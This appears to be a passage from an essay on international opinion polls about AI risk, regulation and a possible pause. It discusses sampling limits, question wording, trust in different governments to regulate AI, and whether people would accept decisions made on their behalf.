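These counts treat poll answers as votes, and in some countries the people polled are not representative of the population. Ipsos interviewed people online, so its Indian and Nigerian samples leave out everyone without internet access. Pew interviewed Indians in person. According to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, only 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI. About a quarter of Indians did not answer the question on concern and excitement, compared with 1 per cent of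 Americans. An online survey would probably have missed many of these people and made Indians look better informed and more decided than they are.

Poorer countries are largely missing from the polling. None of the 25 countries Pew surveyed is in the World Bank's low-income group, which includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Chinese respondents, where pollsters reach them, may be reluctant to criticize a technology their government promotes.

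People who know little about AI can still have views worth counting. Gallup tested questions for its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, on people who had never used AI. Many gave thoughtful answers, and one person in India explained that AI tools improve with more training data, but Gallup planned to check how well non-users understood the questions before drawing firm conclusions. A vote after a public campaign might also produce different answers from a poll, since people would have heard arguments from both sides.

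The wording of a poll question can affect the answers as much as the respondents' nationality. In the POLITICO poll, 55 to 65 per cent of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* reports a poll that asked people in Western countries to pick the three likeliest causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9 to 16 per cent included AI, while 53 to 65 per cent included nuclear war. The results are compatible, because a person can think that AI is a moderate risk and nuclear war a greater one, but a campaigner could use either to claim that the public agrees with her.

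Public support also depends on the options offered. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found in 2025 that 64 per cent of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. That is at least 13 points more than chose the pause in the POLITICO poll a year later, although public alarm had probably grown since. The proof condition may have raised support by letting people back a pause without giving up the benefits permanently.

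A pause can look extreme when a poll also offers a middle option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, respondents preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. The institute asked some questions in several versions and paired each option with the strongest objection to it, which is closer to a real campaign than a bare question. Whoever drafted a worldwide ballot would face the same choices about wording, with far more at stake.

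People's views also depend on what they think AI will do to jobs. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports on a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries. Majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to over 80 per cent in the United Kingdom. But demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest when job losses brought companies no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs, among voters of both the left and the right. A government could therefore win support for faster development in many countries by promising new jobs, even if they never appeared.

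Opinions about AI can also change quickly. Public First did its interviews for POLITICO within a week of 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could escape human control. The Pew interviews took place more than a year earlier. An electorate that voted in a week of alarming news might reject a training run that it would have approved in a quiet week. This is a reason to vote more than once before taking a step that nobody can reverse.

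### Whether people accept others deciding for them

Even if every electorate would decide the same way, people might resent having no part in the decision. The polls contain some evidence about whom they would trust to make it.

Pew also asked people whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, according to IT-Online, 55 per cent trusted their own country, 53 per cent the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. In countries outside the EU, 48 per cent trusted the EU. Trust in one's own country was 89 per cent in India but 22 per cent in Greece.

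The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation* reports that majorities in Israel, Nigeria, India and Kenya trusted the United States to regulate AI, while Americans were split. In a separate comparison in *Public Opinion*, from Stanford University's AI institute HAI, only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country. Kenyans, who have no vote in American elections, may have more confidence in American regulators than many Americans do.

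A defender of national electorates could use this to argue that people abroad would accept an American decision. But Pew asked whether a government would regulate effectively, and a person can expect a government to regulate well without thinking it has the right to decide for her. Trust also depends on who is in power, and people who liked the United States were more likely to trust its regulation of AI.

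A pollster could test this by describing the same AI pause to two groups of Kenyans, telling one that Kenyans had voted on it along with everyone else and the other that the US Congress had imposed it. If fewer people in the second group accepted the pause, the difference would show how much being excluded mattered to them, apart from the outcome.

One rough historical equivalent is the American colonists' protest over tea in 1773. That year the British Parliament allowed the East India Company to ship tea directly to the colonies, which made legal tea cheaper, but kept a tax on it that the colonists had never voted for. Many colonists refused the tea, and protesters in Boston threw a cargo of it into the harbour. Smugglers who sold competing tea had a financial interest in protesting, and some colonists feared that the company would become a monopoly. Still, people who would have paid less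 for their tea were ready to go without it because they had no representatives in the legislature that set the terms.

People may be less keen to share a decision than to take part in one. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered American voters in May 2026 whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI, 51 per cent said yes and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it. If American voters had to approve a wider electorate, approval might depend on which party was ahead that year.
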